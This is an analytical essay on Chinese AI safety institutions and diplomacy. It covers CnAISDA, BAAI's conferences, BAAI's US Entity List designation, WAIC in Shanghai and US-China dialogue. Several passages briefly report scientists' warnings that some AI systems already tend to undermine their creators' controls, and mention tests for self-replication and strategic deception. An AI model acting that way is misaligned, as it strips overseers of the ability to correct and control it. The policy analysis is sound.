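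The Chinese text uses *anquan*, so the meaning depends on context. Sheehan points out that the clause is in a subsection on public security, where it follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and finally cybersecurity. A separate section covers the content that generative AI produces. He concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, rather than censorship.

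The commentaries that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which is a typical frontier risk. In the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The plenum had made AI safety a national priority, but it had not specified which dangers it meant, said who should deal with them or asked for an institute.

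Several groups nevertheless tried to become a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. Shanghai's government set up a local safety laboratory in July, and Beijing's government set up another in September. Zeng ran the Beijing laboratory, which called itself "Beijing-AISI", and the British institute visited it in October. New websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

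Elmgren and Guest saw this rivalry as one reason for the national government's delay. Another was that founding an institute would mean copying a British and American model, which fitted poorly with China's ambition to lead on AI governance. Even with an institute, China might be refused entry to the group of countries that already had them. Chinese representatives had attended the Seoul summit in May but had not signed its statement about building a network of institutes. The network did not invite China to its first conference, held in San Francisco in November.

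### What China set up

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a consortium of existing institutions, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation among its members, along with two research bodies under the industry ministry. The government chose a network and so did not have to pick one of the competing groups.

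CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and at international meetings, and it also advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test advanced models itself, although BAAI and other members do some testing of their own. The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or website in Chinese.

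CnAISDA's relationship to the state is also unclear. Fu Ying said that China had established it "with government support", without specifying which part of the government. Singer and colleagues suggest the backer may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. According to the technology site ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), the head of a centre under that commission spoke at a meeting CnAISDA hosted in Shanghai in July 2025, which is consistent with their suggestion but does not confirm it.

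BAAI's part in CnAISDA appears modest. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and Singer and colleagues single out Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as its builders. None of them works for BAAI, though all four have links to its events or publications.

### How far the influence went

The strongest case for influence concerns public debate. Less than two weeks after signing the red lines statement, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan spoke at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign executives and experts. A research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, hosts the forum. Zhang warned of global catastrophes and said that AI must not cross certain red lines. Xue called for better cooperation with the United States. In an interview the same month, Xue proposed global minimum safety requirements for AI, like those for civil aviation. Concordia AI thought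 these were probably the strongest public statements on safety either had made.

This is the clearest known route from a BAAI event to an official audience, though safety was only part of what that audience heard. The China Development Research Foundation's record of Zhang's speech (2024) opens with his excitement about AI models as brains for robots. The warnings were also partly familiar to the leadership. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang had described human control as a red line at Davos in January 2024, two months before IDAIS met in Beijing. BAAI's meetings gave Chinese experts prominent foreign allies and a more precise list of dangers after the leadership had already accepted the general principle of human control.

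The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris closely resembles the IDAIS statement. The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Paris document says that the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and the Chinese version is even closer because it uses the ordinary word for "distribution". Both texts also support red lines. Yao and Xue were involved in both efforts, so the most likely explanation is that the same people carried the ideas, and possibly the wording, from one to the other.

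The Paris document omits the more demanding proposals. It does not call for registering training runs or link safety rules to market access, and it encourages countries to "increase investment" rather than asking for a third of research budgets. The resemblance may be evidence of IDAIS's influence, but it is little evidence of the public conference's influence, because nobody had drafted anything there.

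Personal connections are weaker evidence. Yao spoke at BAAI's 2023 forum and Xue at its 2022 conference, but both had Tsinghua posts, government contacts and invitations to many other events. They would probably have taken part in any Chinese safety body even if BAAI had never held a conference.

The same problem affects the case of Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who helped open the 2023 conference and represented China at the Bletchley summit five months later. The opening was the day before the safety forum, and there is no evidence that Wu attended it. He was also an obvious choice for Bletchley because he had been an AI researcher and held a senior post in the science ministry. At the China Development Forum in March 2024, he said that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced no new policy and apparently did not mention the Bletchley Declaration.

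The Bletchley summit is a better explanation for CnAISDA. China signed a declaration there that acknowledged possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, and Britain and the United States announced their institutes. These gave Chinese experts a model to copy, and as more countries copied it, a network formed without China. Chinese experts followed that network closely. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), from Fu Ying's centre, Tsinghua CISS, previewed the network's San Francisco conference. The June panel may have encouraged people in China who wanted an institute, but they already wanted one because of the institutes abroad.

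The panel is also unlikely to have caused the Third Plenum's safety clause, because only weeks separated the two events and the Party does not usually write a five-year programme that quickly. China had already issued a joint statement on AI governance with France and held its first official talks on AI with the United States in May.

Singer and colleagues believe that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global governance. Chinese leaders had long worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and having some kind of institute was becoming a condition of taking part. CnAISDA's design supports this reading, since an organisation with an English website and no testing staff is better suited to meetings abroad than to supervising Chinese companies. The scientists' concern may still be entirely sincere. They had a proposal ready when the government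 needed one, and the government could accept it without sharing all their fears.

There is no sign that BAAI's events have led to a binding rule on frontier risks. China's 2023 rules already required developers to register public chatbots and image generators, and 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024. Regulators test these systems before release, which is more than most governments do, but they test mainly for political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The scheme therefore includes some of the measures IDAIS wanted but addresses different risks.

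Technical standards show a similar gap. In February 2024, before the Beijing meeting, a national standards committee published a testing document that mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. IAPS found no reference to long-term risks in the first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on that document. In September, the committee published a voluntary framework that discussed loss of control, and in January 2025 it proposed new standards on that risk.

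Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, agreed to safety commitments in December 2024. These are voluntary too, and Singer and colleagues describe them as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced this language. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writing after Xi spoke at WAIC in 2026, still considered it an open question whether such signals would lead to more safety research or tighter regulation.

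## 2025 and 2026: US sanctions, the rise of Shanghai and the charge of soft power

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List of organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods and technology. A month earlier, China had presented CnAISDA, the network of safety institutions that includes BAAI, at the summit in Paris.

### The listing

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It accused BAAI of obtaining, or trying to obtain, American goods and technology to help modernise China's armed forces, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The committee gave the same reason for listing Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, whose listed address is on the same floor of the same building as one of BAAI's. It said the two had developed large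 AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but did not specify which had developed what or name any project or military customer.

BAAI now needs a licence for everything the US export rules cover, including some products made outside the United States, and officials will presume that they should refuse it. The committee can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

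BAAI called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington reverse it, Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. It described itself as non-governmental and said it published its research, including about 200 AI models, for the whole world. It also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety, Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* for the state newspaper China Daily.

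None of this directly answers the accusation. A laboratory can publish most of its work and still do some for the military, and "non-governmental" overstates the independence of an institute that two levels of local government set up. But the US government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its claim.

The case for the listing is that a state-backed laboratory with large models and an interest in chips could help China's armed forces, whatever its scientists believe about the risk of human extinction from AI. If the accusation is true, hosting a safety forum is no reason to exempt it. BAAI was one of about 80 organisations the department listed that day, more than 50 of them Chinese, so there is little reason to think Washington was targeting the safety dialogue.

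The Wire China, a business magazine, argued that the decision would nevertheless make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. Before the listing, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named BAAI as one of the five most promising Chinese counterparts for foreign AI safety institutes and recommended engaging it on international cooperation. An American official would now find such engagement much harder to justify.

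### Can a Western scientist still speak there?

The listing does not forbid anyone to speak at the conference. The US export regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) do not cover technology that its owner has made public without restrictions, for example by unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested public. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms, but a lecture on published alignment research is clearly allowed.

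A closed meeting does not have this protection. An American engineer who showed BAAI's staff an unpublished method for testing models might need a licence, depending on whether the export rules covered the method. The listing therefore burdens public lectures less than small working meetings, such as the private one that produced the red lines statement in 2024.

American institutions are often more cautious than the law requires. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* includes "lecturing and guest speaking" among the activities to review. When Washington added Tianjin University to the list in 2020, Georgia Tech, which had helped set up a joint institute with it, told its staff that they could share public information and pose for photographs with their Chinese colleagues but could not give them gifts. Georgia Tech's *Guidelines for Permissible & Prohibited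 Activities with Tianjin University* (2021) extended this ban to lapel pins and pencils. Every activity required individual review, and even an accidental violation could bring criminal penalties. It is unclear whether anyone has turned down BAAI for such reasons, but the paperwork could easily deter a busy professor from giving a talk in Beijing.

### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

BAAI held its 2025 conference ten weeks after the listing. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the red lines statement, and Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), gave keynote speeches on 6 June. So at least one prominent Western safety researcher was still willing to take part. But both men teach at Canadian universities, so their participation is weak evidence of how American institutions reacted.

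Yin Yong, the mayor of Beijing, promised support for talent, industry and open-source models. Beijing Daily's summary of his speech does not mention safety. It is unclear what Bengio told the audience, or who else spoke about safety that year.

The 2026 conference took place on 12 and 13 June. In a press release published by Barchart (2026), BAAI claimed more than 10,000 participants on site and over five million viewers online, though many of the online viewers may have watched only briefly. About 1,500 people attended in 2019. The 2026 programme included 25 seminars and about 200 talks and discussions, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026).

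The two most famous guests were American. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, came in person, and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, spoke by video. Neither is known mainly for work on frontier AI risks. Diffie spoke about security, the other meaning of *anquan*, and specifically about how AI could help test cryptographic systems. In a conversation with a BAAI security researcher, he was optimistic that humans and AI would come to understand each other better.

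BAAI included AI safety among the conference topics, but its announcements were mostly about other things. The state broadcaster's report, CGTN (2026), focused on robots and BAAI's new "world model", a system meant to predict how physical things behave, and listed safety last among four topics. Liu's list of topics did not include safety.

One panel discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to BAAI, the participants agreed that "self-evolving AI may become a catalyst for future advances in AI". Two years earlier, the scientists at the meeting that BAAI co-hosted had set as their first red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The two positions are compatible if people approve each step, but BAAI did not mention this condition in its summary. In another session, the founder of Alibaba's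 cloud business and Huang Tiejun, by then BAAI's chairman, discussed the opportunities and risks of releasing autonomous agents.

The participants may have been more concerned than these summaries convey. A journalist who attended for the American magazine WIRED wrote an article headlined *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. Still, none of these accounts of the 2026 conference names a Western AI safety specialist among the speakers. Some may have spoken at the smaller seminars, but in 2023 such specialists had been the main attraction.

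### Shanghai takes the lead

By then, the most prominent Chinese event for AI safety was the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened it in 2024 and 2025. No official of that rank had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). In 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote, his first appearance there in person since the event began in 2018, according to Ma's *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026).

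| | BAAI Conference | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Host | BAAI, with support from Beijing's government | Shanghai, with central government backing |
| Most senior officials | Vice ministers of science (2019, 2023); mayor of Beijing (2025) | Premier Li Qiang (2024, 2025); Xi Jinping (2026) |
| Prominent Western guests | Altman, Hinton and Russell (2023); Bengio and Sutton (2025); Diffie and Barto (2026) | Bengio (2024); Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Eric Schmidt (2025) |
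| Safety events | Full-day forum in 2023, another forum in 2024; a listed topic in 2026 | 15 safety and governance forums in 2024, 16 in 2025 |
| Documents | No joint statement | Shanghai Declaration (2024); Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) |

Chen Jining attended BAAI's opening in 2018 as mayor of Beijing, and in 2024, as Shanghai's Party secretary, he announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at WAIC. The 2025 action plan contained 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. These are more practical than most of what BAAI speakers have proposed. But the plan came out in WAIC's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify any official body responsible for carrying it out.

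WAIC also gave Western scientists access to much more senior officials. Before the 2025 conference, Chen, who sits on the Politburo, met Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI believes this was Hinton's first visit to China, which would mean he gave his 2023 BAAI lecture remotely.

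In 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of WAIC's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. The head of a research academy under the industry ministry warned there that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere at the conference, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that systems that control their own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not previously spoken in public about such risks. His speech is more telling than another warning from Hinton would have been, because China's leadership listens to Zheng and he had no reputation as a safety advocate to maintain.

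The private talks had also moved to Shanghai, where IDAIS held its fourth meeting from 22 to 25 July 2025, immediately before WAIC. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed its "Shanghai Consensus", along with scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier IDAIS statements had treated most of the danger as a future problem, but the signatories now wrote that some systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

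Concordia AI's account does not mention a role for BAAI, which had co-hosted the 2024 meeting. The US listing may have made BAAI a less convenient partner, but there is no evidence that it was the reason. IDAIS has never met twice in the same city. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Meeting just before WAIC was also an obvious way to save senior people a journey. In London the scientists asked governments to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. This request is narrower than the red lines, and rival governments would probably find it easier to accept.

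Concordia AI also joined the Carnegie Endowment and institutes from Oxford and Tsinghua in hosting a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination alongside the 2025 WAIC. Participants could use what they heard but not attribute it to anyone. The workshop was much closer to Track II dialogue than any public forum was, and WAIC made it easier to arrange because so many of the people it needed were already in Shanghai.

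Some of the contrast between the two conferences may be due to reporting. Concordia AI has run its own forum at WAIC since at least 2024, when it published summaries of nearly every talk and put the recordings online. In 2025 it devoted a special edition of its newsletter to WAIC and promised a separate post on the forum, whereas the newsletter gave the 2023 BAAI forum four highlights. English readers can therefore learn a great deal about safety discussions in Shanghai and very little about those in Beijing. But Concordia AI's enthusiasm for an event it helps to run cannot explain the presence of Xi or the premier.

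WAIC's political weight makes dialogue with the West harder. On the day before the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that will mostly help developing countries build up their AI. No major Western democracy joined. In his keynote, Xi asked countries to keep AI "secure and controllable" but also to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an apparent reference to American restrictions. An American scientist at WAIC is now a guest at an important Chinese foreign policy event, while BAAI's conference is still closer to an ordinary academic meeting.

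### The charge of soft power

Soft power is a state's ability to get what it wants by attraction and prestige instead of force or payment. A famous foreign scientist speaking at a Chinese event makes the host look like a responsible leader in AI. The host gives up very little in return, since Chinese speakers can warn about extinction without any Chinese company having to slow down, and the warnings make the government seem more cautious than its rules are. The organisers can use the visitors' names for years without having made them any commitment. In its 2026 press release, BAAI still mentioned Sam Altman's 2023 talk and counted 14 Turing Award winners among past guests, but did not mention that Altman and several of the laureates had come to talk about danger.

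Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, comes closest to making this argument in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He found that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which were mainly about controlling information, and that losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. He then set out a sceptical case that Beijing gives up little by offering to cooperate, while foreign participation could lend legitimacy to Chinese content controls and standards. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong to conclude that the United States should refuse, because even a self-interested offer can produce something that both sides can check.

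Other critics are more cautious. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China's leaders had more reason to show concern about safety now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier and competing for foreign users. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China saw WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) noted that China had recently rejected American "fearmongering" about AI, and that an essay by the minister of state security put social stability first and did not mention extinction.

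All of these writers are discussing WAIC or the Chinese government. The only named critic who seems to have accused BAAI itself of seeking publicity is Jeffrey Ding, in 2019, and he exempted its work on safety. It would be unfair to blame BAAI for the lack of binding rules, since a research institute cannot regulate anyone. But the argument applies more strongly to BAAI in one respect, because it builds large models itself and could adopt and publish strict limits on its own work without waiting for the government. It has not made such limits a prominent part of its conferences.

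One reply to the charge of soft power is that much of the talk is in Chinese and for Chinese listeners, as Logogram has pointed out. Someone who only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to keep warning people at home. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and now an investor, told the Chinese business news service Yicai in September 2026 that people should put more effort into testing the reliability and security of models than into making them more capable. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) shows him making much the same case as in 2024, although he no longer has a conference to promote.

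Wanting a good image can also coexist with real concern, and may even strengthen it, because a government that claims to lead on AI safety gives its own scientists grounds to ask for funding and rules. Some of the resulting work goes beyond speeches. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, and a companion report described tests of 18 large models for signs of dangerous abilities such as self-replication and strategic deception.

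Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 WAIC with Graylin, thought that Chinese views on safety had changed a great deal within a year. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies also noted that this was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, though she doubted that he necessarily meant what alignment researchers mean. Triolo and Graylin disagree less than it first appears, because Triolo was describing research institutes and the top leadership, while Graylin was describing companies and regulators. Even Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand to test a company's model before release. China has more people who can identify a dangerous model than in 2023, but it is still doubtful whether any of them could stop one. BAAI is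 not among the safety institutions that Triolo discusses.

### When governments talk to each other

In late 2025 Xi told Donald Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that the two countries began an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, around the time of Xi's three-day visit to the White House. Officials had held one round of talks in May 2024, but Triolo expected the new meeting to be the first to deal seriously with safeguards for frontier models.

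This makes unofficial meetings less necessary as a substitute for official contact. If the two governments are discussing a subject, an American scientist no longer has to hope that a Chinese professor will pass a message about it to a vice minister. But official talks require technical proposals that diplomats cannot write themselves. Trust also remains low. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

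He thought the most practical idea came from a WAIC session whose speakers took as a model the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. An AI equivalent might be a common way of classifying and reporting incidents, with tests that both countries recognised, and neither would have to adopt the other's laws. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had made a similar proposal at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, calling for "safety in parallel", in which experts would exchange good practice before their leaders tried to reach an agreement.

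Unofficial contact has continued since the summit. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief its staff. That same month, Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, called for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information.

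Conferences in China may still be the easiest place for some of these people to meet. Chinese officials have advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that travellers might reveal technical secrets or that the Americans might detain them. BAAI can host such meetings, but while it is on the Entity List it will be an awkward partner for Americans who want to work on unpublished safety tests. Graylin's contacts asked for removal from US lists more often than for anything else, though he named Alibaba and Tencent, not BAAI, as the companies lobbying for it.
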